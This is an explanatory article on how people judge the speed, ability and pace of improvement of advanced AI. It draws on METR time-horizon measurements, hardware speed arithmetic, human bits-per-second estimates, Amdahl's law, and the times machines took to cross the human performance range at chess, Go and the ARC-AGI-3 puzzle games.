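# Human intuitions about the speed and scale of advanced machine intelligence, and how to test them

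## What do people have to guess about advanced machine intelligence?

Intuitions about advanced machine intelligence are quick judgements, made without calculation, about AI systems that can match or surpass people at intellectual work. They concern how fast such a machine would think, how far it could surpass the smartest people, and how quickly each generation of machines would overtake the last. Nobody has grown up alongside a machine of that kind, so people rely mostly on what they know about other people and familiar tools. Their guesses can be too low, which would leave a government underprepared, or too high, which could lead it to devote money and attention to things that never happen.

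Psychologists, forecasters and AI researchers have started to check how good these judgements are. This is hard partly because two people who disagree about "superintelligence" may mean different things by the word.

### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the ability to do intellectual work, such as solving a problem, learning a subject, making a plan that succeeds, or writing a program that runs. This definition covers results and leaves open what goes on inside. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016) also defined intelligence by results. They acknowledged that it is unclear what counts as intelligence and whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, so they defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. One expert objected that nobody could say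 what a typical human is.

From here on, "human-level AI" means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. This is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which says "most" rather than "nearly all" and compares AI with a typical person rather than a skilled one, so a machine could meet their definition well before it met this one.

A superintelligence is a machine, or a system of machines, that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can only do arithmetic.

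Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long that takes, and Müller and Bostrom asked their experts about periods of two years and thirty years. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the mid-1960s. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about a strong version, in which each AI builds a better successor, faster than the last time, until the process no longer needs people. A takeoff could also happen without this loop, since people could in principle carry AI far past human level through their own research and ever larger computers. The researchers disagreed about whether the loop would speed up or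 slow down, and those at universities were more doubtful than those at the leading companies.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The best-known account of what a superintelligence might be like comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, illustrates the idea with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

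A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. For example, it might translate a long novel in a morning, but no better than a competent human translator would.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, like a hundred thousand ordinary auditors who check every tax return in a country overnight. *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo, adds that the whole must vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. Today's companies and universities therefore don't qualify, even though they achieve things that no single member could.

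A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee could not draft a lease even if it had a thousand years, thought faster, or worked with more chimpanzees.

What people should expect from advanced machine intelligence depends on which form they imagine. According to the reading guide, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only slightly faster than one. Ten people would do about as well as the fast person on tax returns, because that work can be divided. Quality is harder to compare this way, since it isn't obvious what multiplying it by ten would mean. Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually produce the others (a very fast mind would have time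 to design a better one), so the differences are greatest at the start.

### Speed, ability and pace

People who talk about how "powerful" AI will be often conflate three quantities. The speed ratio is how many times faster a machine does a given mental task than a person does. The ability gap is how far the machine's best work exceeds ours, however long the work takes. The pace of improvement is how much better this year's systems are than last year's. Anyone with a clock can measure the speed ratio. The figure for the pace of improvement depends on the measure chosen, and the ability gap has no agreed unit.

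A manager at a software firm can guess correctly how fast an AI works but misjudge which tasks it can do and how quickly it will improve. Suppose that in the late summer of 2025 she guesses that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) works several times faster than her programmers. She is right about the tasks that agents complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But she is wrong if she concludes that the agent can take over her team's two-hour jobs. On test tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. She would also be wrong to assume that such agents will have much the same limits next spring. METR put the task length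 at which GPT-5 had an even chance of success at about 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026 the figure for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Inside the companies that build AI, the speed of researchers' work also differs from the pace of progress. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had no part in the study, estimates that AI must be speeding up researchers' labour perhaps tenfold to double the pace of progress, though she calls the number very uncertain. The labour speedup has to be larger because researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and the easy ideas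 are used up first. On her figures, someone who took "ten times faster" to mean ten years of progress in one would overestimate progress by a factor of five.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most measurements of AI ability rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Benchmark scores are better for ranking systems than for measuring how far apart they are. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent may reflect a small advance or a very large one, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish between them.

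The time horizon is an attempt at a more meaningful scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR's researchers pay professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do a set of tasks against the clock, and average the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

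$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The numbers a and b describe the particular agent. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reaches one half at the 50% time horizon, where t equals $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires more reliability.

This number is easy to misread. A horizon of two hours refers to the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. The person in the comparison is like a new hire who has never seen the project. The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of work, because the tasks are mostly programming and come with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

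Statisticians have found further problems with the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human timings, which are sometimes only estimates. A consistent error in those timings, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The chart is therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than to the current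 level, and it would be unfair to mark down someone whose guess at that level was out by a factor of two.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The best models then had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Twenty months later, in November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relies on reporting by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is down to roughly 3.6 months. The arithmetic hangs together. At one doubling every seven months, 50 minutes would have grown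 to about 6 hours in that time; at one every 3.6 months it grows to about 39. (METR added longer tasks in between, so the match is only rough.)

Models have done less well at work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of capabilities.

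One likely reason for the split is how companies train these systems. A model can practise by trial and error on an enormous scale when a computer can check its answers, but not when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to show. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

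People disagree about how much this matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates in the style of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, he calculates, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because he had to convert one index into another to calculate them. The direction of the difference is believable, though, since METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

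None of this amounts to human-level AI as defined above. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. But a machine that can do a week's worth of programming and cannot design a useful test is unfamiliar to human intuition, because no human colleague has had that mix of abilities.

### Intuitions, forecasts and what anyone can check

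A person who says "AI will be far better at coding by Christmas" is expressing an intuition. A considered forecast specifies a quantity and a date, attaches probabilities, and gives reasons that someone else can inspect. For example, in January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model was then at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised her middle guess to 24 because the trend might have steepened. She gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at around 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

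Her forecast was careful but wrong. The error was easy to find because she had stated the doubling time she assumed, which was too long. An intuition has no stated assumptions to check. Forecasts and intuitions also overlap more than their definitions suggest, since she used judgement, not a formula, to go from under 20 hours to 24.

Some guesses can be checked today. A researcher can ask people how long an agent will need for a task and then run the agent, or ask what 50 minutes becomes after six doublings. Other guesses have answers that outsiders cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that progress had doubled, but it omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for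 that finding as about 1.3 to 3 times, which is consistent with very different futures.

A dated forecast can't be checked until its date arrives, and the test used to check it must still work by then. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so Cotra's middle guess of 24 hours could not be reliably checked until longer tasks arrived.

Guesses about takeoff are even harder to check. They depend on human-level AI arriving first, and a takeoff would probably happen only once, so the outcome couldn't show whether someone was right to give a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance. We may never be able to check guesses about how far machines could ultimately surpass us. The time horizon is based on how long people took to finish each task, but no one finished some of the tasks already in METR's set, so the researchers had to estimate how long a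 person would have needed.

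## How much faster than people could machines think and act?

Informed people disagree widely about how much faster machines think than people do. One common answer is ten million times faster. Another, from early 2024, is that the AI systems of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The disagreement is mostly about what to count as a unit of thought.

### Ten million to one

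The usual argument compares the clock in a modern processor, which ticks about a billion times a second, with a busy neuron, which fires about a hundred times a second. The ratio is ten million. A mind that ran ten million times faster than ours would do 116 days of thinking in one second and more than 1,100 years of it in an hour. People would seem as still as trees to it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch conveys this with slow-motion videos, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky does so with his story "That Alien Message".

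*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more cautious version. If imitating one firing of a neuron required transistors to switch a thousand times in sequence, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through 27 years of thought in a day. This figure is an estimate of what physics permits, not a forecast of what anyone will build.

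The simple division ignores that the brain has about a hundred billion neurons, all working at once. A processor that handled one neuron per clock tick would need 100 seconds to do what the brain does in a hundredth of a second, so at the same two speeds the machine would be ten thousand times slower. *If Anyone Builds It* avoids this problem by imagining separate transistors for every neuron, but today's AI chips do hundreds of thousands of calculations at a time and reuse the same circuits for one part of the network after another.

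### How much a chip does in one tick

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimated how much slower a language model runs than its chip's clock speed suggests. The model writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and must finish each one before starting the next. Each token requires passing numbers through about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two large matrix multiplications (batches of multiplying and adding), one after the other. On the Nvidia chips of the time, a multiplication that made good use of the chip took about 100 microseconds. Two hundred of them took 20 milliseconds, so the model could write about 50 tokens a second.

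The chip does very little in a single clock tick. Fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from its nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. Producing one token takes 20 milliseconds, which is 28 million ticks, or long enough for a busy neuron to fire twice.

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second still describes ordinary service well, but it was never an upper limit. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the top speed of its model GPT-5.6 Sol as 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which puts the standard at about 54. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) explains that on ordinary chips, much of the delay comes from moving the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in from separate memory for every token. Cerebras, the company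 Er writes for, instead keeps the weights on chips the size of a dinner plate, each with 44 gigabytes of memory. By October 2026, OpenAI was also selling a version of GPT-6 Astra that ran on Nvidia's chips at up to eight times the standard speed (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*).

Engineers could in principle build much faster machines. In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own circuit. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain, but would need roughly 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was then rumoured to use. Erdil replied that the speed of light limits how fast signals can cross the chip. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and its clock could run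 at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that many smaller chips with optical links between them would solve this, but conceded that nobody would build the machine, because the same silicon earns more when it runs slower and many users share it.

Heat is a harder problem, and Erdil's figures allow a rough check. He estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though this number is very uncertain. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about as many, but uses 700 watts to the brain's 20. Running a brain's worth of computing ten million times faster would therefore take ten million chips and 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. The chips would also have to fit in a box about 30 centimetres across, because what a neuron does in a hundredth of a second would have to happen in a billionth of a second, and light travels only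 30 centimetres in that time. Nobody can cool 7 gigawatts in a box of that size. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, the computer would need 7 megawatts and could be 300 metres across, which a data centre could manage.

Machines running on anything like present hardware therefore could not think ten million times faster than people. Ten thousand times faster is an upper bound, because that figure depends on designers being able to keep 10,000 chips busy on a single train of thought.

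### Ten bits a second

We can learn little about how quickly a whole person gets things done from the speeds of neurons and transistors. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured a whole person's speed in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this means the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

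Slow fingers don't explain the result. The speedcuber Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft, who move their hands very fast, reached 10. The highest figures in the survey were for reading (28 to 45) and recognising objects (30 to 50).

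The light-sensitive cells of one eye, by contrast, can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to parallel versus serial processing. The eye handles every part of a scene at once, while even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one at a time.

Some neuroscientists think the estimate leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This overestimates the information because it treats each position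 as independent of the one before, and a knee that is bent now will usually still be bent a tenth of a second later.

The measured rate of deliberate activities also depends on what researchers count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measure includes only differences that alter the outcome of the task, such as which key a person presses, but not how hard. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) brings together estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words.

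A more serious problem with comparing people and machines in bits per second is that this measures the choices they produce, not how much thinking went into them. A chess player who spends ten minutes picking one of about 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A typist's rate is about a thousand times higher, but that doesn't mean the chess player thinks a thousand times more slowly.

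The same calculation can be done for a machine, with the same warning. GPT-5.6 Sol writes 750 tokens a second, or about 560 words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 2,800 bits a second, or 280 times the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister had predicted machines that think at "kilobits/s", and said that people should then keep out of their way as snails should keep off the highway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew on their estimate for the same purpose in *Import AI 384*, and called the difference in speed between human and machine thought the best argument for AI risk.

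### Different tasks, different ratios

No single speed ratio describes even one machine. Some rough values are:

| Task | Compared with | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying long whole numbers | a person working by hand | ten billion or more |
| Writing text, fastest GPT-5.6 Sol service | a typist at 120 words a minute | about 280 |
| Writing text, standard GPT-5.6 Sol service | the same typist | about 20 |
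| Programming tasks that an agent completes | a skilled professional | several |
| World-class chess on a home computer in 1997 | a top player | far below 1 |

The value for multiplication comes from the discussion under Erdil's post, where he used it to show that speed at arithmetic reveals little about speed at anything else. The chess example comes from the same discussion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary machines could play at that level only with orders of magnitude more time than a human player. The first machine to do a new kind of intellectual work may also be slow at it.

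The ratios for text depend on which human is chosen for comparison. Few people type 120 words a minute. The New York Times reported that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51, and against a typist of that speed the ratios rise to about 660 and 47. The comparison also assumes that the typist is copying a manuscript, and composing one would take longer. On the other hand, a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives a short answer, and only the answer is useful.

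The time a machine takes to finish a whole task is therefore more informative than how fast it writes. METR's finding that agents work several times faster than professionals on the tasks they complete is the most useful figure here, and far smaller than the ratios for text. The advantage also shrinks when one machine is compared with another. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode writes 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 but worked through the 2,500 questions of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam only seven times as fast.

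Gaining speed also means losing some quality. Nobody has yet built a machine that combines the speed of the fastest model with the ability of the best one, so people who imagine both together are overestimating current machines. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna on its low-effort setting finished fastest, at 0.6 minutes a task, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest for intelligence, on settings that let them think for longer. In June 2026, the fastest of the 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) was Mercury 2, from a company called Inception, which produced 1,075 tokens a second, three times as many as the runner-up.

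### Many copies at once

A company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies of it. At standard speed, a thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol together write about 40,000 words a second, as much as 20,000 very fast typists. As with a team of people, adding copies helps only when the work can be divided, because each copy still works at the same speed.

People can't run many thoughts in parallel. Meister told Scientific American that if we could run 1,000 at once, at 10 bits a second each, the gap between what our senses take in and what we do with it would be smaller. He said that why we can't is "a deep mystery". People can hire colleagues, but colleagues need years of training and have to explain things to one another.

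Erdil granted machines this advantage while denying that they thought faster. He proposed comparing the total computing done by all AIs with that done by all human brains, which he put at about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second. That comparison helps us judge how much work AI could do in a year, but not how long an emergency decision would take. There is also a tradeoff between speed and numbers on the same hardware, since a chip that answers one user very quickly usually serves fewer users in total.

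### Why faster thinking need not mean faster results

Even a correct speed ratio is a poor guide to how soon a project will finish. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, gave the reason in 1967, in an argument about the limits of adding more processors to a computer. Speeding up one part of a job can save only the time which that part takes. If thinking makes up a fraction p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

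$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a 100-day project consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for deliveries, making the thinking 100 times faster cuts the 90 days to 0.9 and the total to 10.9, a speedup of about nine times. If only 50 of the 100 days are thinking, the project still takes 50.5 days, a speedup of about two times. Making the thinking ten million times faster would raise the first speedup to about ten times and leave the second at about two.

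For projects like these, then, it hardly matters whether the true ratio is a hundred or ten million, but it does matter for work that is almost entirely thinking, such as proving a theorem or looking for a flaw in a program.

The effect already shows up in AI products. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, and Er reports that the fast version finished them 5.6 times faster than the standard one. If the fast version wrote text the full 14 times faster, Amdahl's formula implies that writing took about 88 per cent of the standard version's time. The other 12 per cent presumably went on things like running software and opening files. If that part stayed the same, a model that wrote infinitely fast would finish less than nine times faster than the standard version.

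Work outside the computer usually includes a larger part that is hard to speed up. However fast an AI thinks, concrete needs time to set and patients need time to recover. A robot arm that moves 100 times faster needs 10,000 times the energy for each movement, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, and existing motors and joints could not withstand that. An AI that needs a building permit has to wait for an official to read the application.

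Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same, but a fast thinker can change it. A laboratory might need ten rounds of experiments to find a better battery, each with nine weeks of planning and one week at the bench, for a total of 100 weeks. If a machine does the planning 100 times faster, the project takes just under 11 weeks, nearly all of it bench work. If the machine also plans each round ten times as thoroughly, and three rounds are then enough, it spends 2.7 weeks on planning and three at the bench. The project then takes under six weeks, a more than seventeenfold speedup. This larger gain depends on whether more thought really could save seven rounds.

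A fast thinker could also run more experiments in parallel, or replace some of them with simulations. When each step is short, quick answers let people take more steps. OpenAI says that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that with the faster model they can begin to fit several rounds into a working day. Harris makes a similar point about programming, where an agent repeatedly writes, tests and corrects code, so small time savings add up. Both companies have a commercial interest in speed, and neither reports how much sooner whole projects finish.

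These methods have limits. Somebody has to build the extra laboratories, and often nobody can design the second experiment until the first has given its result. Simulation works well where people already understand the physics, as with air flowing over a wing, but badly for the side effects of a new drug, because a good simulation would need data from patients who have taken it. Pure mathematics has almost no slow part to remove, and AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine, since its experiments run on computers but use a lot of computer time. If a doctor wants to know whether a treatment still works after ten years, a faster thinker might find an early sign that predicts the answer, but someone would have to wait the ten years at least once to learn that the sign could be trusted.

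## How far beyond human ability could machines go?

A machine that thought no faster than a person could still surpass people by doing better work. When people guess how much better, they often picture intelligence as a line with dull people at one end and geniuses at the other. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, argued that this line is far too short. The distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein seems enormous because we deal socially only with other humans. On a line that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two people are almost at the same point near the left end, and the line continues far to the right of both.

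His reason is that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by a few genetic adjustments at most, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. A chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two people was the genius. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should instead be "way off on the right".

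AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets out a prediction that other people have drawn from the diagram. (AI Impacts is a research group that looks for clues about AI's future in the history of technology.) If the distance from a dull person to a genius is small, developers should need little effort to take AI across it. Soon after a machine matched the village idiot, it would pass Einstein and keep going. This follows only if very different minds fit on one scale, people occupy a narrow band of it, and nothing holds AI back at the top of that band.

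### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts checked the prediction against history by working out how long machines took to get from a low human level to a high one at particular skills.

| Skill | Lower level | Upper level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | could challenge a respectable amateur (1952) | beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | about 40 years |
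| Chess | beginner (1957) | above the highest human rating (2006) | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner (before 1987) | better than any human (2017) | more than 30 years |
| Classifying images | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The evidence is most detailed for chess, where players have Elo ratings, which are used to predict who will win. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at about 800, though that figure comes from a diagram with no stated source. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating, so AI Impacts judges that machines passed the best human players in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902.

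The Go dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The three-year figure for images, from AI Impacts (2020), covers a narrower range of human ability than the others because its upper end is a trained person rather than a world champion.

Board-game programs took far longer than weeks to cross the range of human ability. But each of those programs could do only one thing, and AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently.

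A much faster crossing took place in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from the foundation's standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only what it writes down. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's reviews, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

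These percentages are not shares of games won. If a typical successful player finishes a level in h moves and the machine takes a moves, the machine's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so a machine that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A score of 79 per cent could mean that a model finished every level with about 12 per cent more moves than the person, or that it matched the person on most levels and failed some of the last ones. The March scores really were dismal, though. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of moves, so every finished level earned at least 4 per cent. With a total of 0.5 per cent, a model can't have finished more than about one or two levels per game on average.

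Part of the rise came from the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September. It needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent with a similar setup.

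AI therefore went from almost nothing to better than a typical successful player in under six months. This doesn't show that the range of human ability is narrow in general. The foundation had designed the games to be easy for people and hard for AI at the time, and the models had been in development for years before those six months began. If researchers keep writing tests that are just too hard for current models, they will keep seeing AI cross the human range quickly.

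Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, but he pointed out that it had so far taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. Both remarks are fair, since whether a few years seems slow or quick depends on whether one expected weeks or another half-century.

### How wide the human range is

People differ enormously in what they achieve. AI Impacts mentions a 1957 study in which the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Scores vary even on puzzles meant to be easy for humans. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, one of the people behind the ARC tests says that the average person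 scored 66 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series, though any five to ten people together would have had all the right answers.

Similar brains can therefore produce very different results, just as similar bodies can. The fastest runners have the same basic design as mediocre ones but run a mile about four times as fast.

AI Impacts also argues that such a wide range doesn't imply that AI must take a long time to cross it. Every child is born with some new harmful mutations, and if these affect the brain, people will differ in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a car makes it slower, but an engineer can't learn from that how hard it would be to build a faster car. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has nearly the same brain structure as a healthy one, and nobody thinks AI developers would find it easy to get from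 one to the other.

Yudkowsky's picture has some support on the separate question of how far people are from chimpanzees. Many psychologists have looked for a single new ability that made humans special, such as grammar or the understanding of other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that no such ability is needed. They propose that the human brain evolved to store more information and pass more of it per second between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that this increase was enough to produce language, mathematics and other uniquely human abilities.

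The theory predicts that other animals will partly succeed at supposedly human tasks but fail as the tasks get longer. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open one- and two-step puzzle boxes by watching, but only children aged three to four copied the three-step solution. *Chimps can do something that AI can't* (Flam, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that fits the same pattern. Chimpanzees chose between two canisters that might contain fruit. When researchers revealed that one clue had been only a picture of fruit, the animals discounted it and went back to weaker clues that they remembered.

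If more capacity of the same kind once turned an ape's mind into a human one, then more capacity might produce a comparable change in a machine. This is an extrapolation, and the theory doesn't specify how much more would be needed or establish whether capacity has the same effect in a computer as in a brain. It also doesn't help assess the claim about Einstein, because Cantlon and Piantadosi make no argument about differences between people, and they say that animals are too specialised for one definition of intelligence to cover every species.

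### Whether one scale fits people and machines

The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of ranking intelligence along a line. She told Flam that people, including AI researchers, treat intelligence as a magical substance that each of us is born with some amount of. She called this a "funny kind of folk idea" that makes no sense in cognitive science. Flam asks whether cats or dogs are more intelligent, and the answer depends on which abilities we care about.

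A single scale of intelligence can still be useful within a group whose members are built alike, even if intelligence isn't a substance. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score can predict anything. AI models that lead on one benchmark also tend to lead on others. Putting people and machines on the same scale is harder.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. The kinds of question that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models struggled to count objects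 and to read text in pictures, which people found easy.

This complicates the village-idiot diagram. A researcher can say that one group is further along than another if both find the same questions hard, but otherwise the ranking depends on the mix of questions. OpenAI saw the same unevenness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled an open mathematics problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, but scored badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

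AI therefore passes people at one skill after another, and there may be no single day when it crosses the human range. By the time a machine matches people at the last few skills, it could be far ahead of them at most others. A superintelligence has to excel at *almost all* intellectual work, so when a machine becomes one depends on its weakest skills.

### A model's best work and its reliable work

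How far ahead of people a model seems also depends on whether we judge it by its best attempt or by how consistently it succeeds. Kelly and colleagues asked each model 544 questions, six times each. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related ones. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Over 16 tries across a family, each of them was almost certain to be right at least once, but the chance of being right all 16 times averaged 85.8 per cent.

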